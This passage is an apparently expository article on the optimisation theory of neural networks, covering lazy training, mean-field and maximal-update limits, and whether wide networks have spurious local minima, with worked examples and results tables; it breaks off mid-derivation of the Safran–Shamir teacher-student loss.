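Now take m neurons with an output factor α(m):

h(θ) = α(m) (φ(θ_1) + … + φ(θ_m))

Here θ_j contains all the weights of neuron j, and φ(θ_j) is its contribution to the output. If the neurons start at independent random weights and their contributions have mean zero, we can estimate each part of κ:

- The starting output is a sum of m terms that largely cancel, so it is of order α(m)√m.
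- ‖Dh‖² is of order m α(m)², because the neurons' contributions to the kernel add up.
- ‖D²h‖ is at most of order α(m), because each neuron has its own weights and no second derivative mixes two neurons.

The distance to the target is at most of order α(m)√m + 1, so κ is at most of order

(α(m)√m + 1) · α(m) / (m α(m)²) = 1/√m + 1/(m α(m))

This goes to zero whenever m·α(m) grows without bound. With the kernel scaling α(m) = 1/√m, both terms equal 1/√m, and training becomes lazy as the width grows. With α(m) = 1/m, the right-hand term stays at 1 however wide the network is.

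The scaling matters because it determines how much each neuron's contribution must change during training. To change the output by order 1, the sum over the m neurons must change by about 1/α(m), where α(m) is the scaling factor, so each contribution must change by about 1/(m α(m)). With 10,000 neurons, that is 0.01 if the factor is 1/√m, 1 if it is 1/m, and 10,000 if it is 1/m². As the width grows, the required change shrinks toward zero with 1/√m, stays the same at the critical factor 1/m, and grows without bound with 1/m².

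So a single neuron can be lazy, and an infinitely wide network need not be. In deep networks, though, it is hard to increase the width without also introducing the scaling that makes training lazy. Chizat and colleagues acknowledge that in very large networks with more than two layers of independent random weights, the initial variance of the weights essentially has to be inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron, or the first gradients explode or vanish. This standard choice makes training lazy as all the layers widen. They claim that the networks that perform well are far from this limit.

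### A lazy network can stop at a spurious minimum

A model with enough weights is easy to train in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues prove that any smooth model with a large enough α converges exponentially to the global minimum if its kernel matrix is positive definite at the start of training and its initial output is small enough.

Their Theorem 2.5 covers models with too few weights to fit every target. It assumes that the starting output is zero and that the rank of Dh is constant near θ_0. For large enough α, gradient flow then converges exponentially to a local minimum, which in general is not global. The functions that weights near θ_0 can produce form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all functions. When α is large, the relevant part of this surface is nearly flat, and gradient flow converges to the point on it closest to the target. Small changes to the weights only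 move the output along the surface, so they cannot lower the loss further. Weights far from θ_0 might fit the target exactly, but gradient flow does not reach them because it stays near θ_0 when α is large.

Chizat and colleagues observed this in a teacher-student problem with d = 100 inputs, k = 3 teacher neurons and m = 50 student neurons. They minimised the population loss with stochastic gradient descent. The student had more neurons than the teacher, so its lowest possible loss was zero. It trained well from small starting weights, but from large ones its loss levelled off above zero. For a range of intermediate starting weights, the loss was still falling slowly when they stopped training.

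The extra width did not help the lazy student because 50 neurons have only 5,050 weights, while the population loss corresponds to an unlimited number of examples. Lazy training can reach a good solution only if the network has enough weights to fit the target while staying near its starting point.

### Lazy training of convolutional networks

A lazy network may predict new data poorly even when it fits its training data. Chizat and colleagues trained a 50-neuron student on N = 1,000 examples from the same kind of three-neuron teacher, and found that its test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the test loss of the linear approximation. In a two-dimensional version with 20 neurons and 15 examples, the training loss came close to zero from both small and large starting weights, but the neurons turned towards the teacher's three directions only when the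 starting weights were small. With large starting weights, they barely moved.

To see whether laziness could explain the success of practical networks, they trained VGG-11, a convolutional network for recognising images, on CIFAR-10 with α between 1 and 10⁷. Accuracy fell substantially as α grew and then levelled off. They also widened VGG-11 and another convolutional network, ResNet-18, seven- or eightfold and compared ordinary training (α = 1) with lazy training (α = 10⁷):

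| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did worse even than two linear methods with fixed features, which had reached 82.3% and 84.2%. This is strong evidence that ordinary training of these networks is not lazy, but weaker evidence about the best a lazy network could do, because the lazy networks did not fit even their training data, although they had more weights than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to bad conditioning, meaning very small eigenvalues of the kernel. They also cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that avoided this problem and reached 77.4%.

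### The mean-field limit

With the critical factor 1/m, the output is an average over the neurons:

f(x) = (1/m) (a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_m ReLU(w_m·x))

Neuron j has parameters θ_j = (a_j, w_j) and computes Ψ(θ_j) = a_j ReLU(w_j·x). The network's output f is the average of these terms, and their order doesn't matter, so f depends only on the distribution μ of the neurons' parameters, with f = ∫ Ψ(θ) dμ(θ). As m grows, the m points θ_j can approach a continuous distribution, and training becomes a flow of this distribution. Theorists call this the mean-field limit, by analogy with physical systems of many particles in which each particle responds to the average of all the others.

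The function f is linear in μ, and the squared loss is convex in f, so the loss is convex in μ. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) builds on this fact. The loss is still non-convex in the weights, because averaging two distributions is different from averaging two weight settings. In the first section's example, swapping two neurons gave two solutions with zero loss, but averaging their weights gave a positive loss. Averaging two distributions means taking half of the neurons from each. Both solutions have the same distribution, so averaging leaves it unchanged and the loss stays at zero.

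Convexity in μ is not enough for gradient descent, which can only move neurons continuously and cannot make them vanish in one place and appear in another. Let

J(θ) = E[(f(x) − y) Ψ(θ)(x)]

This is the rate at which the loss changes if we add a small quantity of neurons with weights θ. Under gradient flow, with time rescaled by a factor of m, each neuron moves downhill on J:

dθ_j/dt = −∇J(θ_j)

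The function J changes as the neurons move, because it depends on the errors. The flow stops when ∇J is zero at every neuron. For ReLU neurons, a global minimum also requires J to be non-negative everywhere, including at weights that no neuron has. If J is negative in a region with no neurons, adding neurons there would lower the loss, but the gradient may not move the existing neurons there. In the extreme case, neurons that all start with the same weights keep identical weights throughout training, so the network can only compute what a single neuron could.

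### Why diverse neurons reach a global minimum

Chizat and Bach avoid these traps by starting with neurons in every direction. Their argument also needs homogeneity. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron, including its output weight, multiplies its contribution by four. If r is the length of θ_j and η is its direction, the length therefore changes at the rate

dr/dt = −2r J(η)

A neuron grows exponentially for as long as J is below some fixed negative number in its direction. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, turn this into a short proof for smooth neurons:

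1. At the start, the neurons cover all directions. The flow moves these directions continuously and reversibly, so it cannot open a gap, and the neurons still cover all directions at any later time.
2. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not a global minimum. Then J is negative for some directions. Choose a negative level and let the region R contain all the directions where J lies below it.
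3. Once the flow is close to its limit, neurons on the boundary of R move inwards, so none can leave. Their total weight grows exponentially.
4. This contradicts the assumption that the flow converges.

So if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. Gaussian starting weights, which are common in practice, cover all directions. Chizat and Bach also prove a version for bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, in which only the output weight has to scale. The kink in the ReLU violates their smoothness assumptions, so they replace each weight with its signed square.

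The theorem gives neither a convergence rate nor a sufficient width. It requires neurons that cover every direction, which no finite set can do, so strictly speaking it applies to no finite network. In 2021 Bach and Chizat had only estimates of the required number of neurons that grow exponentially with training time, and they could not prove that the flow always converges. Like the kernel theorems, Chizat and Bach's theorem concerns only where descent goes, so it does not rule out spurious minima that persist at every width, which a later section discusses.

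In experiments, modest widths seem to be enough for training to find a global minimum. With d = 2 and a teacher of four neurons, Chizat and Bach found that a student with five neurons failed to find the global minimum, while students with 10 and 100 neurons succeeded. Bach and Chizat later used d = 100 and a teacher of ten neurons, with 30 runs at each width. They counted a run as successful if its final loss was below 0.001, and the success rate rose quickly towards 1 as the width increased beyond ten. They could not explain mathematically why moderate widths succeed and described this as an open question.

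### Bringing the guarantee down to finite width

A finite network starts with a sampling error, because m random neurons only approximate the starting distribution. The squared error in the output is of order 1/m at first, but the errors in the neurons' positions can grow during training. The standard argument bounds the squared error by exp(Lt)/m, times a power of d, where L measures how sharply the gradient can vary. The width has to grow exponentially with the training time t to keep this bound small. Such bounds are useful only for training times up to about log d, and many problems need much longer training.

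Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, removed the exponential for a class of teacher-student problems. They bound the distance between the finite and infinite sets of neurons by a polynomial in d and t, divided by the square root of m or N, whichever is smaller. The bound requires, among other conditions, that the landscape is strongly convex for any neuron already close to a teacher neuron, and that disturbing one neuron has a limited effect on the others. They checked the conditions for labels that depend on a single direction of the input. In the cases they considered, the infinite network takes a time of order d^(s/2) to find this direction, where s ≥ 4 measures how faint the initial signal is. The finite network can then follow the infinite one if its width and the number of examples are of order d to a power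 proportional to s.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, bounded the error for all time. They showed that errors grow at a rate of at most a constant times √L_t, where L_t is the loss of the infinite network at time t. If L_t falls faster than 1/t², the integral of √L_t over all time is finite, and so is the total factor by which errors grow. If that integral is also at most of order log d, a network can reach a loss of ε with numbers of neurons, training examples and gradient steps polynomial in d/ε. If L_t falls as t^(−c), the squared difference between the finite and infinite networks is at most a power of d times m^(−c/6), or times 1/m if c is at least 6. The outputs stay close even though individual neurons may drift far from their infinite-width paths.

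By this result, whether a network is wide enough depends on how fast training converges, which Chizat and Bach's theorem does not establish. Glasgow and Bruna assume a smooth activation function and fast decay, which they observed in many of their synthetic examples with smooth enough targets. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) studies the speed of convergence, including for the population loss of infinitely wide ReLU networks. According to Glasgow and Bruna, the rates it proves for these networks are polynomial, require a smooth solution, and apply only once training is already close to a solution. For two-layer linear networks, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves an explicit global rate that also holds for a finite random sample of neurons. No comparable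 result seems to exist for general non-linear networks.

*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the theorem to GELU and SiLU activations, to networks with several outputs, and to a single attention layer, the building block of language models, with attention heads in place of neurons. The extension gives no rate and still requires the assumption that the flow converges.

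A different approach adds random noise to the weights during training. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) studies this for deep networks with smooth activation functions, trained by gradient flow with a penalty on large weights. The proof still uses the neural tangent kernel, but it doesn't require the weights to stay near their initial values. Instead, it uses an inequality modelled on the second law of thermodynamics to show that the kernel is unlikely to lose its positive eigenvalues as the weights move. The expected loss falls exponentially to a floor if β, the inverse of the noise temperature, is at least of order N/λ and the width is at least of order βN/λ, up to logarithmic factors. Here λ is an eigenvalue that measures how distinct the training inputs are.

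If λ is of order 1, the required width is at least of order N², or about a million neurons for 1,000 examples. Reducing the noise lowers the floor but increases the required width. These widths are large, but the result shows that a finite deep network can be guaranteed to converge without having to stay near its starting point.

### Feature learning in deep networks

The mean-field limit does not extend easily to deep networks. If each layer after the first divides its sums by the width m, the random terms largely cancel, and at infinite width the inputs to the neurons in those layers start at zero (*Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, 2021). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that a network with more than four layers then starts at a critical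 point.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, looked for a better scaling among all schemes that set the layers' multipliers, starting variances and learning rates as powers of the width. They proved that every stable and non-trivial scheme of this kind leads to either a kernel limit or feature learning, but never both. The usual way of setting up a network and the neural tangent kernel scaling both lead to a kernel limit.

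The maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, changes the kernel scaling in two ways. The output weights start at order 1/m rather than 1/√m, and the learning rates of all the earlier layers are m times larger. The weights between hidden layers still start at order 1/√m, so the signal doesn't shrink to zero as the width grows. The network's initial output is close to zero, and the updates to the hidden layers are large enough to change what every neuron responds to. The updates are called "maximal" because larger ones would make training unstable as the width grows. With a single hidden layer, μP coincides with the mean-field scaling.

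Yang and Hu reported that the infinite-width μP network outperformed kernel methods and finite networks at learning word representations and at recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. Chen and colleagues compared scalings in three-layer networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and found that the features both changed substantially and stayed diverse only under μP.

Chen and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for infinitely wide networks of any depth under μP. The output weights stop changing only when the feature vectors of the N training inputs, each multiplied by the network's error on that input, add up to zero. If these vectors are linearly independent, every error must then be zero. Chen and colleagues prove the harder step, that the vectors stay independent as training changes them, for smooth activation functions and under mild conditions on the inputs. As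 in Chizat and Bach's theorem, if training converges, it converges to a global minimum. They do not prove that training converges, how fast it would do so, or at what finite width the result holds.

The following table compares the three limits.

| Limit | Output scaling | How far neurons move | Do features change? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | Sum of m neurons divided by √m | About 1/√m each, which vanishes as m grows | No | Exponential convergence to zero training loss if the kernel is positive definite; at finite width, if m exceeds a polynomial in N |
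| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | Sum of m neurons divided by m | Order 1 | Yes | If the neurons start in all directions and the flow converges, it reaches a global minimum; no general rate or width, but polynomial width is enough if the loss falls faster than 1/t² (Glasgow and Bruna) |
| Maximal-update (any depth) | Output weights start at order 1/m, weights between hidden layers at order 1/√m | Enough to change each neuron's response by order 1 | Yes, in every layer | If training converges, it reaches a global minimum (Chen and colleagues); no rate or width |

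## Does a network wider than its training set still have bad local minima?

The convergence theorems of the last two sections concern gradient descent from a random start. The starting point would matter much less if wide networks had no spurious minima. But networks with at least as many hidden neurons as training examples (m ≥ N) can still have them. Many researchers believed otherwise, and a weaker version of their belief is true.

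### Spurious minima of a single neuron

If a single ReLU neuron has input weight w and output weight fixed at 1, its squared loss on one example with input 1 and label 1 is (1 − ReLU(w))². The loss is zero at w = 1, but it is 1 at every negative w, where the neuron is off, or "dead", and the gradient is zero. Every negative w is therefore a spurious local minimum.

The flat part of the ReLU causes this problem, and a strictly increasing activation function removes it here. But Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1996 that a single neuron with the sigmoid activation σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is smooth and strictly increasing, can have exponentially many spurious minima. A small example shows how this can happen. Let the neuron compute σ(wx), and give it two examples: input 10 with label 0.5, and input 1 with label 0.95. The sum of the squared errors is

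g(w) = (σ(10w) − 0.5)² + (σ(w) − 0.95)²

The neuron fits the first example at w = 0 and the second at w ≈ 2.94, so it cannot fit both. The global minimum is near w = 0.02, where g ≈ 0.20. Once w exceeds about 0.5, σ(10w) is so close to 1 that the first error hardly changes with w, so descent fits the second example and stops at a spurious minimum near w = 2.94, where g ≈ 0.25. A ridge where g reaches 0.36 separates the two minima.

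With d inputs, we can put a copy of this pair of examples on each coordinate axis. The sum of squared errors becomes g(w_1) + … + g(w_d), and each weight can be at either of g's two minima. The error therefore has 2^d local minima (more than a million for d = 20), only one of which is global.

This example works only if the neuron cannot fit the data. Ding and colleagues report that Auer, Herbster and Warmuth also proved that if a sigmoid neuron can fit its data, all its local minima are global. A network with m ≥ N can fit any labels, which raises the question of whether it also has no spurious minima.

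### The claim that m ≥ N is enough

A classical theorem appeared to confirm this for networks with one hidden layer of m ≥ N sigmoid neurons, provided that some input coordinate has a different value in every example. A 1996 survey by Monica Bianchini and Marco Gori treated it as one of the main results on neural network optimisation.

The proof uses the m × N matrix of the hidden neurons' outputs on the training examples. If this matrix has rank N, the output weights alone can fit any labels. Because the loss is convex in the output weights, it decreases along the straight line from the current output weights to ones that fit the labels perfectly. The matrix has a lower rank only on a set of hidden weights with zero volume, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights is enough to leave this set. From any point, a global minimum can therefore be reached by a tiny change followed by a path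 of strictly decreasing loss.

That much is correct, but it does not rule out spurious minima, because the tiny change may itself raise the loss. Sun and colleagues illustrate the gap with a network of one neuron, one example and two trainable weights, whose loss is (1 − vσ(w))². For this example they choose σ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8, which gives

(1 + v(w − 1)²/8)²

At v = 1 and w = 1 the loss is 1. Nearby, v is still positive, so the loss is at least 1 and the point is a spurious minimum. Changing w to 1.1 raises the loss to about 1.0025, and lowering v from 1 to −800 then takes the loss steadily down to zero. The loss therefore has the property used in the proof even though it has a spurious minimum.

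An earlier theorem had a similar problem. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021) recount in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* that Poston and colleagues claimed in 1991 to have proved that wide sigmoid networks have no spurious minima. In 1999 Ida Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Egbert Boers objected that the proof used an unusually strict definition of a local minimum and did not rule out spurious minima in the ordinary sense. Even so, in 2017 Quynh Nguyen and Matthias Hein conjectured that all local minima are global in a class of deep networks with one very wide layer.

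### A spurious minimum at any width

Ding and colleagues refuted the classical claim with a construction that works at every width. Its smallest case has three examples with inputs −1, 0 and 1, and we can give them the labels 0.17, 0.47 and 0.17. The network has m sigmoid neurons with thresholds:

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1 x + b_1) + … + a_m σ(w_m x + b_m)

With every w_j at 0 and every b_j at −1, equal positive output weights a_j can make the output 0.27 for every input. The errors are then 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, and the loss is 0.01.

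If a small change to the weights changes the three outputs by Δ(−1), Δ(0) and Δ(1), the sum of squared errors changes by

0.2 [Δ(−1) − 2Δ(0) + Δ(1)] + Δ(−1)² + Δ(0)² + Δ(1)²

The squares cannot be negative. The old output was constant, so the bracket depends only on the new weights and equals the sum over all neurons of

a_j [σ(b_j − w_j) − 2σ(b_j) + σ(b_j + w_j)]

The sigmoid is convex for negative arguments, so this second bracket is also nonnegative, and a_j stays positive after a small change. The loss therefore cannot fall, and the point is a local minimum. It is spurious whenever m ≥ 3, because three sigmoid neurons can fit three labels exactly.

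The labels form a hump, so a good fit has to curve downwards in the middle. Near this point in parameter space, every neuron can only make the output curve upwards, so the best nearby fit is a flat line. Adding neurons doesn't help if they all start in the same state.

In the general construction, Ding and colleagues likewise look for labels whose errors are orthogonal to every first-order change in the outputs and have a non-negative inner product with every second-order change. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities in the errors. With d inputs, they involve the constant vector, the d coordinates, and the d(d + 1)/2 products of two coordinates. They have a solution if these vectors are linearly independent, which requires N > d²/2 + 3d/2. In deeper networks, Ding and colleagues make all the later weights positive so that the changes keep their direction from layer to layer.

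The count also explains why very small training sets behave differently. With one-dimensional inputs, the errors must be orthogonal to the constant vector and to the vector of inputs. For two distinct inputs, these two vectors span all possible errors, so the errors must be zero. With three inputs, one direction remains, which is (1, −2, 1) in the example.

Ding and colleagues first conjectured that wide networks with strictly increasing activations have no spurious minima. They proved this for one training example and, under further conditions on the activation, for two. Their proof failed for three examples and three neurons, which led them to the counterexample.

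### Three theorems on wide networks

The three main theorems of Ding and colleagues cover different activations and sets of labels. "Generic" inputs are all inputs except a set of zero volume.

| Activation | Network | Inputs | Labels with a spurious minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and curved near some point, such as sigmoid, tanh or softplus | Any depth and width, with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer | Generic, N ≥ 3 and N > d²/2 + 3d/2 | At least one choice for each set of inputs |
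| Linear on some interval, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU or ELU | Any depth, with every hidden layer wider than the input and a perfect fit possible | Generic, N > d + 1 | Almost all |
| Sigmoid | One hidden layer, m ≥ N | Generic, d = 1 and N > 5 | A set of positive volume |

The theorem for smooth activations refutes the classical claim, which covered any labels, but it relies on specially chosen ones. If the labels in the three-point example changed slightly, a small tilt of the flat line could lower the loss. The sigmoid theorem addresses this problem in one dimension. Its proof merges all the neurons into one, finds a strict minimum of the one-neuron network, which persists under small changes to the labels, and then splits the neuron up again.

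Ding and colleagues consider the restriction on d mild because practical datasets can have more than d² examples, but it excludes some standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values per image, so the theorem for smooth activations would require more than 4.7 million images, and the training set has 50,000. These theorems therefore leave open whether smooth networks have spurious minima on such data for typical labels. The answer is clearer for ReLU networks, because the ReLU theorem covers almost all labels.

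### Minima that ReLU networks inherit from linear models

A ReLU network can have bad local minima even when none of its neurons are dead. If the biases are large enough, every neuron is on for every training example, and the network computes a linear function of the input on those examples. The neurons all stay on under small changes to the weights, so if the network already computes the best linear fit, no small change can lower the loss.

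Goldblum, Geiping and colleagues (2020) proved in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* that for every local minimum of a linear model whose rank is at most the network's smallest width, a deep ReLU network has a local minimum with the same outputs on the training data. Widening the network does not remove this minimum. The minimum is spurious whenever the network can fit the training data better than the linear model, as it can on almost any standard benchmark.

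They then trained a multilayer network on CIFAR-10 from several unusual starting points:

| Starting weights | Loss at start | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.60 | 0.006 |
| Copy of a trained linear classifier, all neurons on | 1.570 | 1.570 |
| Thresholds raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 |
| Thresholds random between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 |
| Thresholds random between −10 and 10, trained without momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 |

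A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.30, so two of these runs learned almost nothing. At the end of each run, the gradient was small and the estimated smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was not negative. This suggests that the runs ended at local minima, although a numerical test cannot rule out that the loss was still falling very slowly. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that spurious minima are more common than researchers had believed, and that training avoids them because practitioners have refined their starting weights and optimisers.

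### No bad valleys

A network with at least three neurons can escape the spurious minimum in the three-point example without the loss rising. First, we make the output weights of two neurons equally negative and raise that of a third to compensate. The output stays at 0.27, so the loss does not change. Then we give the two neurons small opposite slopes, w and −w. Their linear parts cancel, and what remains curves downwards, so the loss falls.

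Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, generalized this kind of escape into a property of the whole landscape. They defined a spurious valley as a connected piece of the set of weight settings with loss at most c, for some c, where the piece contains no global minimum. A landscape has no spurious valleys exactly when every point is connected to a global minimum by a continuous path along which the loss never rises. The loss may stay constant along part of the path, so spurious minima can still exist, but not strict ones, where every nearby point has higher loss.

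Venturi and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if its width is at least the dimension of the space of functions its neurons span on the data. A function on N examples is a list of N numbers, so this dimension is at most N, and a width m ≥ N is enough. The theorem covers every continuous activation, including the ReLU, and every convex loss.

Suppose that the hidden neurons' outputs do not yet span the whole space. Since there are enough neurons, the others can reproduce the output of at least one of them. We can shift that neuron's output weight onto the others without changing the network's output. Its output weight is now zero, so we can change its input weights freely until it contributes a new direction. Repeating this makes the outputs span the space without changing the loss. Since the loss is convex in the output weights, we can then lower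 it to the global minimum by adjusting those weights alone.

A network can sometimes avoid spurious valleys with far fewer neurons than training examples. With the activation z² and d-dimensional inputs, neurons span a space of dimension at most d(d + 1)/2, however many examples there are. For d = 10, a width of 55 therefore removes all spurious valleys. Only polynomial activations have a limit that doesn't depend on the number of examples.

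*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2020) proves a slightly weaker result for deep networks. It defines a bad basin as a closed and bounded set of weights that contains no global minimum and has higher loss at all nearby points outside it. A landscape without spurious valleys has no bad basins, but the converse can fail. The theorem rules out bad basins for fully connected networks of any depth with any continuous activations, as long as the last hidden layer has at least N neurons and some input coordinate takes a different value in every example.

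The wide layer can also come earlier if no later layer is wider than the one before it and the later activations are monotone. Li and colleagues regard such widths as close to those used in practice because the widest layers of the image networks VGG and Inception have about 3 million and 1.3 million neurons, while ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. However, those networks are convolutional, and the theorem is about fully connected ones.

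Width N is a threshold for strict spurious minima, at least in the worst case. For any N distinct one-dimensional inputs, Li and colleagues construct labels and a network with N − 1 neurons that has a strict spurious minimum. With N neurons, no such minimum exists.

Petzka and Sminchisescu studied the same question for deep networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. They constructed spurious minima in arbitrarily wide networks, which disproves Nguyen and Hein's conjecture. They also showed that if one layer has more than N neurons and the later layers do not widen again, every spurious minimum belongs to a region with an exit. In such a network, arbitrarily close to any point there is another from which a path leads to zero loss without the loss ever rising.

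### An exit that gradient descent does not take

A path along which the loss never rises is useful only if the training method follows it. In the dead-neuron example, the path runs along the plateau from negative w to zero and then down to w = 1. Gradient descent starting on the plateau doesn't move along this path, because the gradient there is zero.

The two-weight loss (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)² has no spurious valleys either. From v = 1 and w = 1, we can lower v to −2 while the loss stays at 1, and then raise w to 3, where the loss is zero. But gradient flow from nearby points does not follow this route. It keeps u² − 2v² constant, where u = w − 1. If v starts positive and u² is less than 2v², v can never reach zero, and u shrinks until the flow stops on the line of spurious minima at w = 1. From v = 1 and w = 1.1, for example, it ends at v ≈ 0.9975 with a loss of 1.

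If v and u start as independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, about 30% of starts end at a spurious minimum. The example is artificial, since few practitioners would choose this activation, but it shows how weak the guarantee is. Gradient flow can get trapped from a large share of starting points even when the landscape has an exit from every spurious minimum.

Petzka and Sminchisescu expect the random noise in stochastic gradient descent to move it along such a region until it gets out, given enough time. They also point out that, for almost every dataset, sigmoid networks with at least two neurons in each hidden layer have spurious minima "at infinity", which the network approaches only as some of its weights grow without limit.

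### How much of weight space contains spurious minima?

If spurious minima exist but occupy a tiny part of weight space, a random start may rarely meet them. For ReLU networks we can count. Each neuron is either on or off for each training example, and the resulting pattern of mN switches divides weight space into regions. Inside a region with one hidden layer, a critical point must satisfy

Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) A_ij x_i = 0 for every neuron j with a non-zero output weight

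where A_ij is 1 if neuron j is on for example i and 0 if it is off. These are md linear equations for N errors. If N of them are independent, all the errors must be zero, and every critical point in the region is a global minimum. A spurious minimum inside a region is possible only if the pattern makes the equations unusually dependent. The threshold suggested by this count is md ≥ N, or m ≥ N/d, which is far less than m ≥ N when the inputs have many dimensions.

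*Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (Soudry and Hoffer, 2017) analyzes binary classification with squared loss and Gaussian inputs. It proves that as the number of training examples N grows, the regions of weight space with suboptimal local minima that misclassify more than a fixed fraction of the examples become exponentially small compared with the regions that contain global minima. The theorem requires the input dimension d to grow faster than √N but no faster than N, and the hidden width m to exceed N/d by a factor of about log⁴N.

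They also trained networks with one hidden layer and about as many weights as examples, after dividing the classes of each dataset into two groups:

| Dataset | Examples N | Inputs d | Neurons m | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 70,000 | 784 | 89 | 0% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 3,072 | 16 | 0% |
| ImageNet (reduced images) | 1,280,000 | 12,288 | 105 | 0.1% |

The result of sixteen neurons for 50,000 images is striking and agrees with the count of equations, but the theorem doesn't predict it, since log⁴N is about 14,000 for N = 50,000. Soudry and Hoffer also warn that descent from a large part of weight space can still end in a small region, and their theorem does not cover minima on the boundaries between regions.

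In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) removed the Gaussian assumption and the limit of infinite N. They proved that if m is at least N/d and at least of order log(N/(εd)), then for all but a fraction ε of the possible on-off patterns, the interior of the corresponding region contains no spurious minima, except possibly at points where an output weight is zero.

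However, many of these patterns never occur. With d = 2 and N = 10, a neuron without a threshold can produce only 20 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns, so the patterns that do occur could all lie in the exceptional fraction. All patterns occur for generic inputs only when d ≥ N, and in that case the theorem describes the actual landscape.

For one-dimensional inputs, Karhadkar and colleagues could list the patterns that occur. A neuron with a threshold is on for all the inputs on one side of some point, so N inputs allow 2N patterns. If the m neurons include enough different patterns, the equations are independent. The width needed follows from the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many random draws it takes to collect a complete set. A width of 2N log(N/ε) is enough for all but a fraction ε of the regions to have no spurious minima, even on their creases. For N = 100 and ε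 = 0.01, that is about 1,840 neurons, many more than N.

The researchers also measured volume, because one kind of region can be numerous but occupy little total volume. For Gaussian starting weights, a width of order N/d plus a logarithmic term makes the equations independent with high probability, as long as the inputs are not too similar. In their experiments, with 100 random starts for each setting, the required width grew in proportion to N when d was fixed and stayed constant when d grew in proportion to N.

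### Why random starts can still succeed

The neural tangent kernel connects these results with the convergence theorems. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality implies that the kernel matrix K cannot be positive definite at a spurious minimum, so K has a zero eigenvalue at every such minimum. In the three-point example, a small change to the weights can, to first order, only shift or tilt the flat line. K therefore has rank 2 at any width, and the error vector (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) lies in its null space.

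A random start almost never looks like this, because independent random neurons differ from one another. In very wide networks, K is positive definite at a random start and stays so during training. The convergence theorems are therefore compatible with those of Ding and colleagues, which concern a carefully arranged state of the neurons that a typical run never approaches.

A positive definite K at the start does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. In the two-weight example, K equals u⁴/64 + v²u²/16, which is positive at almost every start but shrinks to zero along the 30% of paths that end at a spurious minimum. The results on regions have the same limitation. Karhadkar and colleagues need only the rank of the gradients at a point, not a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K along a path. Widths near N/d can therefore be enough for their results, while the convergence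 theorems for squared loss require widths that grow as a power of N.

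## Can gradient descent get stuck even when a perfect solution exists?

Most of the spurious minima in the previous section depend on specially chosen labels or unusual starting weights, so they rarely arise in ordinary training. Safran and Shamir studied a simpler problem, in which a small network is trained to match the outputs of another of the same size, and found that gradient descent often fails from ordinary random starting weights. With 20 neurons, 94% of their runs ended at a spurious minimum.

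### A problem in which only optimisation can fail

The teacher and the student each have k neurons, with no thresholds and with all output weights fixed at 1. The teacher's weight vectors v_1, …, v_k are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the student minimises the population loss

F = ½ E[(ReLU(w_1·x) + … + ReLU(w_k·x) − ReLU(v_1·x) − … − ReLU(v_k·x))²]

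Because the Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction, we can rotate the inputs so that the teacher's vectors lie along the coordinate axes. The teacher then adds up the positive coordinates of the input. With k = 2, this is the example from the first section.

In practice, a network may train badly because it is too small for the task or because the data are too few or too noisy. The student here can copy the teacher exactly, and the population loss corresponds to unlimited data without noise, so these causes are ruled out. If training ends with a positive loss, the optimisation is the cause.

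According to Safran and Shamir, several researchers had studied this loss hoping to prove that it has no spurious minima. Their positive results covered only a single neuron, starting points close to a solution, or a restricted part of weight space. Others had noticed that gradient descent sometimes failed on such problems. But a run that stops making progress may only have slowed down near a saddle, so it does not prove that a local minimum exists.

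### The loss in terms of lengths and angles

To prove that a minimum exists, we need the loss without the expectation. Expanding the square leaves expected products of two ReLUs, so it is enough to calculate

q(w, v) = E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)]

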